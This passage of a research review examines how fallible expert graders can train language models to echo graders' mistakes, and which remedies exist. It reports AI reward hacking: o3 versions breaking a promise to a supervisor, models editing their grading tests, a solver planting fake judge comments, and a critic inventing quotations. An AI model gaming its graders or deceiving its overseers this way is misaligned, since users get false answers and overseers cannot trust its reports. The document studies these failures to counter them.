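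Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022) applies the argument to a hypothetical general-purpose model that understands how people train it. When its evaluators are wrong and the model has the right answer, it scores higher by agreeing with them than by being honest. In Cotra's example, the Catholic Church trains a model in the 1400s, and the model discovers that the Earth orbits the Sun.

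Cotra expects better-informed graders to correct some of these mistakes but still reward the model for learning their remaining biases. In the earlier example of 100 questions, a model that always gave the true answer would score 60 with lay graders and 90 with informed ones, while one that predicted the graders perfectly would score 100 with either. Informed graders therefore cut the advantage of predicting the grader from 40 points to 10.

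Cotra did not consider small deceptions of this kind catastrophic in themselves. She worried more about how a model that had learned to look for such opportunities would behave once people could no longer follow its work.

### Two theorems about evaluation simulators

Friedl and colleagues turned these arguments into theorems. They represent the situation as a network of variables connected by cause and effect. Three of the variables are the truth, the evaluator's verdict and the model's answer. The reward is 1 if the answer equals the verdict and 0 otherwise. The theorems use three definitions:

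- **Evaluation simulator:** a model that gives the answer its evaluator considers most likely to be true.
- **Robustly capable:** said of a model that earns the highest possible average reward under every change in how the variables behave. For example, a robustly capable weather model that learned its wind gauge had jammed would stop relying on the gauge and estimate the wind from its other measurements.
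- **Learnable mistake:** a case in which, given what the model can observe, the evaluator's most probable verdict differs from the most probable truth.

If the model's estimates in the antibiotic example are accurate, the experts are making a mistake that a model can learn. They will most likely judge ten days to be correct, although the correct answer is most likely five.

The first theorem is that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable model is an evaluation simulator and therefore dishonest. The reward depends only on matching the evaluator's verdict, so a robustly capable model gives the most probable verdict, "ten days". An earlier result by Richens and Everitt implies that a model that adapts perfectly to every change must have an accurate picture of how its environment works. The model therefore answers "ten days" even though it believes five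 days is most likely to be true.

Without that last step, the model might say "ten days" because it believed the guidelines, which would make it wrong but honest.

The second theorem covers evaluators who make no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere. Suppose a developer trains a model only on treatments for which the guidelines are correct. Rewarding the most probable truth then favours the same answers as rewarding agreement with the specialists. After training, a user asks about the antibiotic. An honest model answers "five days" and a simulator answers "ten", though both would have received full marks on every training question. Friedl and colleagues prove that a training method that does not favour some robustly capable models over others may produce the simulator.

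This limits what a developer can achieve by removing doubtful questions from the training set. Flawless grades remove the reward for copying mistakes, but they don't guarantee that the model won't copy them later. The theorem gives no probability for that outcome, and it doesn't rule out solutions that examine more than the model's behaviour.

Friedl and colleagues also have a more encouraging result. If a model has enough information to identify the truth and is capable enough to use that information, its honest answers are exactly the true ones, so correct feedback rewards honesty. They add that evaluators' mistakes may leave this incentive intact if the model can't predict those mistakes.

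### What the theorems assume

The most demanding assumption is robust capability. The first theorem assumes that the model makes the best possible use of its information under every change, but no real model does. A real model may miss a pattern in the experts' mistakes, or learn it only after far more training than the developer can afford.

The first theorem also assumes that there is a single answer and a single reward, that the answer affects only the reward, and that the best way to answer depends on how the environment behaves. Even under these conditions, the result holds for "almost all" environments, which in mathematics allows rare exceptions.

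Both theorems assume that the model and its developers divide the world into the same variables and understand each question in the same way. They do not cover a model whose concepts match no human ones, because it would be unclear what counted as an honest answer from it. They also assume that each question has a single value as its answer, which fits "How many days?" better than a request to explain a disputed treatment.

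A model can meet the definition of an evaluation simulator without representing a specialist internally, because the definition concerns only its answers. It might just tend to choose the longer course. Whether it is also dishonest depends on what it believes, and training on a wrong answer key could change its belief, its answer or both. Yue and Vance's students could still name most of the capitals they had learned to withhold, which shows that an answer can change while the knowledge remains.

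### Measuring how far a model follows its grader

The theorems don't show how much real models depend on their graders. Ordinary tests can't measure this, because when the grader rewards doing the task, a model that optimizes for the grader's approval behaves the same as one that optimizes for the task itself. A model's written reasoning is also a poor measure of this dependence. OpenAI found that its o3 model reasoned about graders and oversight increasingly often during training, but this reasoning accompanied both good and bad behaviour.

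*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, tested behaviour directly. It calls a model "reward-seeking" to the extent that the model's actions depend on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. An example appears in a shorter account of the work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026). A user asked a partly trained model for a random odd number, but the model answered "4". Stray data in the prompt had indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers.

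Hints in a prompt don't work as a general measure, because capable models may suspect a test. In one case, GPT-5.5 recognised the conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote the code that users were said to prefer. The researchers therefore changed the models' beliefs by training them further on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts, all written as if a certain claim about the grader were true. The documents described what the grader rewarded but did not show AI models acting on it, so the models had no behaviour to copy.

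Changing a belief about the grader alone would give an ambiguous result. A model that learned that graders liked double quotation marks in computer code might start using them because it assumed that users liked them too. The researchers therefore always set the grader against another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership. One copy of the model learned that the grader preferred double marks and users preferred single ones, and a second copy learned the reverse. Both kinds of mark work equally well in the programming language they used. The measure is

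grader gap = share of the first copy's programs with double marks − share of the second copy's programs with double marks.

If the shares are 70% and 40%, the gap is 30 percentage points in the grader's favour. A negative gap would be in the users' favour. The researchers used the logarithm of the odds instead of percentages when averaging over several features of code, so that features close to 0% or 100% could still show a change.

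To check the measure, the researchers trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the measure identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, it showed the model trained to please users leaning slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that model, which is plausible because the original model already favoured the grader. Even so, the measure did not always recover the preference they had tried to create.

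### What the measurements found

The main experiment used four versions of o3, saved at different stages of a training run that aimed to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the average grader gap grew from the early to the late versions, whichever party was set against the grader. The gaps between other pairs, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little. The growth in the grader gap was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others.

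Later versions may have absorbed the documents better. The small changes in the other gaps do not fully rule this out, because better absorption would magnify an existing preference for the grader but leave a gap near zero where there was no preference. Højmark and colleagues examined this and several other explanations and concluded that none adequately accounted for the growth.

The next experiment tested honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool, even though it needed the tool to finish its work. The documents for one copy described a grader that rewarded finishing the task by any means and an OpenAI leadership that demanded honesty, while the documents for the other copy described the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

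| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so the documents did not teach it to be dishonest. Believing that the grader wanted honesty made it keep its promise, even though the same documents stated that the company's leadership wanted the task finished. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, produced a similar pattern.

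The grader gap was also larger after training that should increase reward-seeking. Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained two models on programming tasks, and both had learned to cheat by editing the tests that graded them. On one feature of code, the average gap was 86 points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the figures were 15 and 2. The documents never mentioned this way of cheating, which suggests that the models had learned something broader than this one method.

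These results are good evidence that training can make a model more responsive to its grader, but the increase was observed in one training run, and most of the tasks were short and simple. A small gap could mean that a model was indifferent to its grader or that it failed to recall the documents. The extra training may have changed the models in other ways, and future models might recognise that the false beliefs were implanted.

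The study's largest limitation for expert grading is that its tests concerned coding style, promises and reports, and the grader in the documents was an automatic program. A model that breaks a promise to satisfy such a program might also give a false medical answer to satisfy a specialist, but the study did not test this.

### Why a limited model might still follow the truth

Copying a grader's suspected mistakes raises a model's score only if more than half of its suspicions are correct. Suppose the experts' answer key is wrong on 50 of 1,000 questions. A model that knows all the true answers suspects errors on 100 questions and is right about 40 of them. If it gives the answer it thinks the experts chose on all 100, it gains 40 points where the key is wrong and loses 60 where the key is right. It scores 20 points lower than if it had given the true answer every time.

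A model with limited capacity might therefore learn habits that lead to true answers, such as weighing evidence, because they work across many subjects and earn most of the available reward. It could do this without representing a grader. The finding that isolated grading errors rarely affect a model's answers to new questions supports this view.

The argument is much weaker when one simple rule, such as "prefer the longer course", predicts many of the experts' mistakes. More capable models should also find subtler patterns. Cotra thinks it is risky to hope that training will be powerful enough to produce an extremely capable model but too weak to find a strategy that reliably gets more reward.

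That reply is about which behaviour training rewards most, but training does not always find that behaviour. The o3 results suggest that training can move a model towards it, but they don't show how far the model would go when the grader rarely makes mistakes.

A more direct experiment would need a subject in which researchers can compute the correct answers and build graders that make a predictable mistake. After training a model with those graders, the researchers could give one copy of it documents in which the graders still use the old answer key, and another copy documents in which they now use a corrected one. Both sets of documents would have to describe the same evidence and expert opinion, since a model might otherwise change its answer because it had learned something about the subject. The researchers would then ask both copies new questions of the kind affected by the mistake.

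| Answer if the grader uses the old key | Answer if the grader uses the corrected key | What the model has probably learned |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' mistake | Truth | To predict the grader |
| Truth | Truth | To follow the truth |
| Experts' mistake | Experts' mistake | The mistake itself, as a belief or a habit |

In the last case, neutral questions like those in the MASK benchmark could help show whether the model believed the mistake. Researchers could also vary the model's capability and how easy the mistake was to predict. If capable models kept giving true answers even when an obvious rule predicted the grader's errors, the first theorem would be a poor guide to real training. If they switched to the grader's answer as soon as they could predict it, weaker models would have stayed honest mainly because they lacked the ability to predict it.

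## Ways to rely less on the experts' answer

A model gains from predicting the grader's answer instead of the correct one only where the grader is wrong. Developers can therefore reduce the problem by correcting errors in answer keys or by basing the reward on something other than an expert's answer.

### Reviewing keys that models dispute

A developer can find wrong answer keys without using much expert time by having strong models answer every question and sending an expert only the questions where the models disagree with the key. The expert then keeps the key, corrects it or removes the question. The physics audit found many real faults in roughly this way.

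Such a review misses any mistake that the model shares with the experts, and it can make the model look better than it is. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, the model matched 40 of the 50 wrong keys, so it scored 895 although only 865 of its answers were true. If reviewers examine all 105 disagreements and make no errors, they correct 10 keys and the model's score rises to 905. The model still gives only 865 true answers, so the score now overstates its accuracy by 40 questions instead of 30, even though the keys have improved. The 40 remaining wrong keys all match the model's answers, so further training will reinforce those mistakes.

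A developer can estimate how many wrong keys remain by also reviewing a random sample of the questions on which the model and the key agree. In this example, a sample of 100 would contain four or five wrong keys on average, and only about 1% of such samples would contain none. The reviewers shouldn't know which questions the model disputed, because they may look harder for mistakes in those. Neither kind of review will expose a mistake that the whole field shares.

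### When a wrong challenge succeeds

Reviewers can also replace a correct key with a wrong one because a model argued well. The table assumes they accept 90% of challenges to wrong keys and either 10% or 30% of challenges to correct ones. The accuracy figures are for questions with correct keys.

| Model | Wrong keys challenged | Correct keys challenged | Wrong keys corrected | Correct keys spoiled (10%) | Correct keys spoiled (30%) |
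|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% accurate, shares most of the experts' mistakes | 10 | 95 | 9 | 9.5 | 28.5 |
| 90% accurate, makes independent mistakes | 45 | 95 | 40.5 | 9.5 | 28.5 |
| 98% accurate, makes independent mistakes | 49 | 19 | 44.1 | 1.9 | 5.7 |

The review does slightly more harm than good with the model in the top row, even if reviewers reject nine out of ten false challenges, but it is clearly worthwhile with the model in the bottom row, even if reviewers are easy to persuade.

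The danger grows if a successful challenge earns the model a reward. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on maths problems with only a judge model to score it. One trick it learned was to declare problems flawed, which earned it high rewards despite wrong answers. But the complaint is sometimes correct, as it was for the physics question about an electron's travel time.

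A safer procedure would withhold any reward for a challenge until an expert has ruled on it. The expert could solve the problem again before seeing either answer, then compare the two solutions, unlabelled and in random order. The developer could also give reviewers, without telling them, persuasive but false challenges to answer keys it has already verified, and count how many they accept. This would provide an estimate of the rates assumed in the table.

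### Several answers, dates and disputed questions

Some questions need more than one answer in the key. This works well in the telephone lease example because both permitted treatments are right. An accountant could list the figures from both, and the grader would accept either.

On the antibiotic question, a key might accept both "five days" and "ten days". In the earlier group of ten answers, with six "two days", three "ten days" and one "five days", the average score would then be 0.4, and each five-day or ten-day answer would score 0.6 above it. Training would remove the dangerous two-day answer without removing the true one. But the true answer and the experts' false one would get the same reward, so the model would probably still say "ten days" most of the time, because it started out saying that more often than "five days". Longer lists of accepted answers also make guessing easier,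 and the grader needs a rule for responses that mention every option.

Dates help when the world or the evidence changes. The developer stores the date, source and reason with each key, writes the date into the question if the answer depends on it, and sets a time for the next check. In the simple model of ageing used earlier, where a share *r* of the correct keys goes out of date each year, the stale share reaches *s* after

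−ln(1 − *s*) ÷ *r* years.

To keep the share of outdated answers below 5%, a developer would have to recheck the answer keys about every five years if 1% go out of date annually, every 20 months if 3% do, and every six months if 10% do. Each check only updates the keys to the experts' current view, so it can't correct errors the experts still share. Adding a date to a question can also turn a useful question into a historical one, when a patient wants to know how long to take the tablets now.

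Developers can also remove questions that divide the experts. The model then keeps whatever answer it had already learned, which may be better than training it towards a narrow majority, but it learns nothing about the dispute. Friedl and colleagues' second theorem is another reason for caution, because flawless grades on the remaining questions don't guarantee honest answers to the removed ones.

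Questions marked as contested can stay in training, with the model rewarded for describing the experts' disagreement accurately. Someone has to decide how much disagreement makes a question contested. If a few objectors are enough, the model will lose points for plainly stating a well-established fact. If the threshold is a third of specialists, a correct minority of 10% will go unmentioned. If all the experts make the same mistake, the question won't be marked as contested at all.

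### Proofs, experiments and outcomes

Each of these fixes still relies on an expert's judgment. For some questions, a developer can instead reward the model based on a result that doesn't depend on what experts believe.

Formal proof is the clearest example. A person or a program translates a statement into a language such as Lean, the model writes a proof, and the checker accepts it only if every step is valid. An accepted proof earns the reward even if every specialist expected the opposite. Before November 2026, an answer key that gave the exponent of matrix multiplication as 2 would have marked 9/4 wrong, but a proof checker would have accepted a valid proof of 9/4.

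The weak point is the translation of the problem into a formal statement. If the translation leaves out a condition, the model can earn full marks for proving a different claim. The checker also gives no reward for a true statement that the model can't yet prove, so on hard problems the model may rarely get a reward to learn from.

Experiments can check a wider range of answers. For example, running a computer program on a set of tests may take seconds, though a pass shows only that the program handles those tests. In a blog post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that tests don't measure whether code is easy to maintain, as good code should be, and that an AI agent might discover it can raise its reward by changing the tests.

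Medical experiments are slow and expensive. Suppose 10% of patients relapse after ten days of antibiotics and 12% after five. A trial would need about 3,800 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. A developer can't run a trial for every answer, but it can use published trial results.

A developer can also ask the model for the probability of a future event, wait for the outcome, and grade the forecast with the Brier score. For example, the model could estimate the probability that a planned trial will find five days of treatment as good as ten. To avoid the wait, the developer can ask about events that happened after the model's training data ended, as long as no news of them has reached the model.

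Outcomes are a less reliable reward for advice, because people who follow different advice often differ in other ways. Suppose 4% of mild cases and 14% of severe cases relapse, however long the treatment. If 90% of patients on five-day courses have mild infections, but only 40% of those on ten-day courses do, then 5% of the first group and 10% of the second will relapse. A reward based on these records would teach the model that short courses prevent relapses, even though the length made no difference.

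| Reward | Questions it can settle | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Mathematics, and software with an exact specification | Whether the formal statement matches the question |
| Experiment | Claims that someone can test at a reasonable cost | What to measure, and how large a difference matters |
| Later outcome | Forecasts of events with a clear result | How to define the event, and how long to wait |

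None of these methods can determine what a response should do, such as how firmly to urge a worried patient to see a doctor. Most of HealthBench's requirements seem to be of this kind. Brown-Cohen and Kenton think that nearly all tasks have some elements that a program can't check, and they expect developers to rely increasingly on judge models for them.

### Debate training

A judge model may do better if it reads an argument against the answer before it decides. In debate training, a solver answers a problem, a critic argues that the solution is wrong, and a judge decides whether the final answer is correct. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a single Gemini model to be both solver and critic on competition-style maths problems. The judge was a smaller model that stayed fixed and could solve about 67% of the test problems itself. The model in training started slightly below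 that level but soon overtook the judge.

The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes favoured the solver, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic earned 0.25. The researchers had an answer key but used it only to measure accuracy, except in a comparison run that trained on the key directly.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after a debate | 74.7% |
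| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate, at 74.7, therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training with a judge (72.6) and training with the key (77.3).

Debate raised peak accuracy by only two points, but it made a larger difference later in training. With the judge alone, accuracy fell after the peak while the reward kept rising. The solver had learned to insert comments written as if they came from the judge or the critic, and by 60% of the way through training it did so in almost every solution. With debate, accuracy stayed near its peak. This is valuable because a developer without answer keys couldn't tell when accuracy had peaked, and so wouldn't know when to stop training.

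The researchers also weakened the judge by removing its hidden reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words. Debate with one critique then worked less well, but letting the solver answer the critic raised accuracy almost to that of ordinary debate with the normal judge.

The critic also learned tricks. In early runs with no limit on length, its critiques grew longer until it won on almost every problem, and the solver's accuracy collapsed. The researchers prevented this by limiting critiques to 150 words, which also leaves less room to explain a subtle error. Against the weakened judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question. It was told to confirm correct solutions, but it got no reward for doing so and rarely did late in training.

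Brown-Cohen and Kenton don't require the critic to be honest. They compare it to a defence lawyer who makes the best case regardless of guilt, and they discard its arguments after training, so users see only the solver's answer. But they worry that the critic uses bluffing and capital letters to fool the judge rather than finding faults. Kenton and colleagues cite a similar experiment by another group on easier problems, in which accuracy rose but the critic increasingly exploited the judge with spurious objections.

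Debate removes the answer key, but the judge still has its own beliefs. The critic can challenge a solver's answer of "five days" by citing a guideline that the judge has probably also learned, or an answer of "ten days" by citing the trials. The judge will reach the correct answer only if it follows the evidence and gives up its earlier view.

An experiment by Kenton and colleagues suggests that this may be difficult. They trained a critic with correct labels, rewarding it for persuading the judge of the true verdict. The critic learned slowly, although the same model quickly learned to recognise correct solutions for itself. The researchers suspect that the judge was too hard to sway or its feedback too noisy. Mathematics is also easier to judge than many subjects, because a judge can check a step for itself. A persuasive falsehood may be much harder to detect when the judge has to weigh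 conflicting medical trials.

### Peer prediction

Peer prediction needs no judge of correctness. It rewards an answer for how much it helps to predict other participants' answers. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026), which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR, several models answer the same question. A separate small model, here called the predictor, estimates the probability of one participant's answer before and after it reads another's. The participant whose answer it reads earns

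log(probability after reading) − log(probability before reading).

An answer that doubles the predicted probability earns log 2, or about 0.69, and one that halves it loses the same amount.

This can reward a minority opinion. Suppose 80% of participants believe "ten days" and 20% believe "five days", but someone who believes five has probably seen the new trials, and 40% of that person's colleagues will agree. If a participant answers "five days", the predictor raises the probability that a colleague answers "five days" from 20% to 40%. If the participant answers "ten days", the predictor lowers that probability to 15%. The table shows the average reward for a participant who believes five days is enough.

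| Share of colleagues who also answer "five days" | Reward for "five days" | Reward for "ten days" |
|---|---|---|
| 40%, as the predictor assumes | +0.10 | −0.08 |
| 20%, because nobody else has seen the evidence | −0.09 | −0.01 |

In the top row, the participant earns a higher reward by dissenting honestly, even though a colleague is more likely to say "ten days", because correctly predicting a rare answer earns more than correctly predicting a common one. This is similar to how the surprisingly popular answer beats the most popular one. In the bottom row, no one else has the participant's evidence, and the participant does better by conforming. The method therefore gives more protection to a minority whose members share evidence than to a lone discoverer.

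An assumption of the main theorem explains the difference between the rows. If all participants and predictors share the same beliefs about how people's answers are related, nobody gains by lying while the others are honest, and no other stable pattern of behaviour gives a higher reward. Qiu and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic. They prove an approximate version for large, varied groups of participants and predictors from the same population, provided their beliefs don't differ too widely. Neither theorem covers participants who collude. Both also concern honesty rather than correctness, so if every participant sincerely believes the wrong answer, "ten days", they will all give it.

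To test the method in training, the researchers first used 50,000 false answers to teach an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to deceive. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores over answers with low ones. This restored most of the lost accuracy, even with a predictor of only 135 million parameters, and worked better than using a 7-billion-parameter judge. But the same training had little effect on ordinary models. The experiment is good evidence that peer prediction can undo learned deception, but it gives little reason to expect the method to correct honest mistakes.

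Peer prediction also worked unevenly across subjects. The correlation between a model's peer prediction score and its accuracy was about 0.8 in mathematics and biology, close to zero in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. In one test with four participants, deceptive answers outscored honest ones when at least half the participants were deceptive. A much smaller predictor was less vulnerable to this. The researchers think a weak predictor can be an advantage because it can't work out the answer alone and has to rely on the participants' answers.

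### Unsupervised elicitation

A developer may not need other participants if the model already knows the answer. Unsupervised elicitation tries to bring out that knowledge without human labels. It goes further than rewarding a model's own majority vote, described earlier, because it looks for a pattern that makes sense of many questions together.

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, start with a collection of claims and search for the set of true and false labels with the highest value of

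*α* × (how well the model predicts each label from all the others) − (number of contradictions).

The number *α* sets the balance between the two parts. Without a penalty for contradictions, the search could give every claim the same label, which would make the labels very easy to predict. The search begins with a few random labels, usually eight. At each step the model labels one more claim based on the others, and the program repairs any contradictions, such as two different answers to the same sum both marked true. It keeps the new label if the total improves, and occasionally when it doesn't, so the search can escape a bad start. The developer then trains the model on the finished labels.

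In one test, five human labellers and a model had to tell which of two blog posts a man had written. The labellers were right 60% of the time. After training on its own labels, the model was right 80% of the time, about the same as when it trained on correct labels. The bloggers had stated their own gender, so the researchers could measure accuracy without relying on the labellers' opinions. But the labellers had no particular expertise, so the result shows that the method can beat lay graders but doesn't show whether it can beat specialists.

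On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the model scored 90.9% with its own labels and 92.0% with correct ones. Experts mostly get these questions right even though the public doesn't, and the model has presumably read the experts' answers. The test therefore shows that a model can reject a popular error when better information is widely available. If five days is enough but nearly all the medical literature recommends ten, the model has much less correct information to draw on.

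Wen and colleagues also used unsupervised elicitation to train a chat assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4. On average, it scored about the same as an assistant trained with professional human labels, higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and code. But the method can only find concepts that are already prominent in the model. When the researchers invented a preference for poems that mention the sun, the model did no better than guessing, because mentioning the sun was unrelated to how it already rated poems.

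Sometimes a concept other than truth stands out. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of such methods, including a variant of Wen and colleagues' search that takes less compute. It also tested methods that learn from easy labelled questions and then move to harder ones. When the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of two solutions to a maths problem, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. When the task was to identify which political statements were factually correct, nearly every method's labels matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy.

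The methods also assigned too much confidence to answers on questions with no factual answer. On a mixture of maths solutions and claims about what is politically right, they assigned about as much confidence to the political claims as to the maths. Combining several methods, or adding easy questions with known answers, helped only in some cases.

The antibiotic question could go wrong in a similar way. Medical text refers to guidelines constantly, so "agrees with the guidelines" may be more prominent in a model than "works in patients". The labels would then be consistent and easy to predict from one another, but wrong wherever the experts were wrong. Canavan and colleagues warn that such a failure would go unnoticed, because developers use these methods when they have no correct labels to check against.

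Developers can also draw on a model's knowledge by training it to be honest on material they can check. In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) used five settings in which Claude models stated things they apparently knew to be false. The researchers trained the models on honest replies to unrelated prompts that encouraged deception. The average share of honest responses rose from 27% to 52%, and to 65% when the prompt also encouraged honesty, which still left about a third dishonest. This training might help a model that believes "five days" but has learned to say "ten", though it can't help one that believes the guideline.

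### Developers' written rules

Some developers also publish rules for how their models should treat expert opinion. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, January 2026) describes itself as playing a crucial role in training Anthropic's Claude models. Its section on honesty says Claude's confidence should follow the evidence, even where this conflicts with official scientific or government bodies. Claude should also "disagree with experts when it has good reason to", and it breaches honesty if it gives a deliberately vague answer to avoid controversy. The same section advises Claude to be cautious about promoting its own views because it talks to so many people.

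OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, whose October 27, 2025 version recommends limiting the harm from a model's mistakes by avoiding factual errors, expressing uncertainty and giving users the information they need to make their own decisions (OpenAI, 2025). *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by thezvi, lists the rules in the February 2025 version, which include taking an objective point of view and not lying. Anthropic's wording directly addresses conflict with official bodies, while these OpenAI rules address it indirectly, through objectivity and uncertainty. Under either set, a model with good evidence for a five-day course should tell the patient about both the evidence and the ten-day guideline.

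But a written rule does not change what a grader rewards. If the answer key lists "ten days", a model that answers "five days" scores zero, however well its answer follows the rule. The developer has to turn the rule into training examples or make it a large enough part of the reward to outweigh matching the key. If matching the key earns 1 point and a careful account of the evidence earns at most half a point, "ten days" still scores higher.

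Grading by the rule also brings back the earlier difficulty, because a judge model that rewards disagreement "for good reason" has to decide which reasons are good, and it may share the experts' mistakes. Wen and colleagues suggest letting a model label which of two responses follows a constitution better, but they would still have people check that the model interprets the constitution as intended.

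*SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google against their developers' published rules and found consistent discrepancies, even though a model from the same developer did the grading. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), two OpenAI researchers call the Model Spec a "north star" that the company keeps working towards. Their evaluation also uses a grader model with a rubric. If that grader treats the guideline as correct, it could mark a well-supported "five days" as a factual error and record that the model broke a rule it had actually followed.
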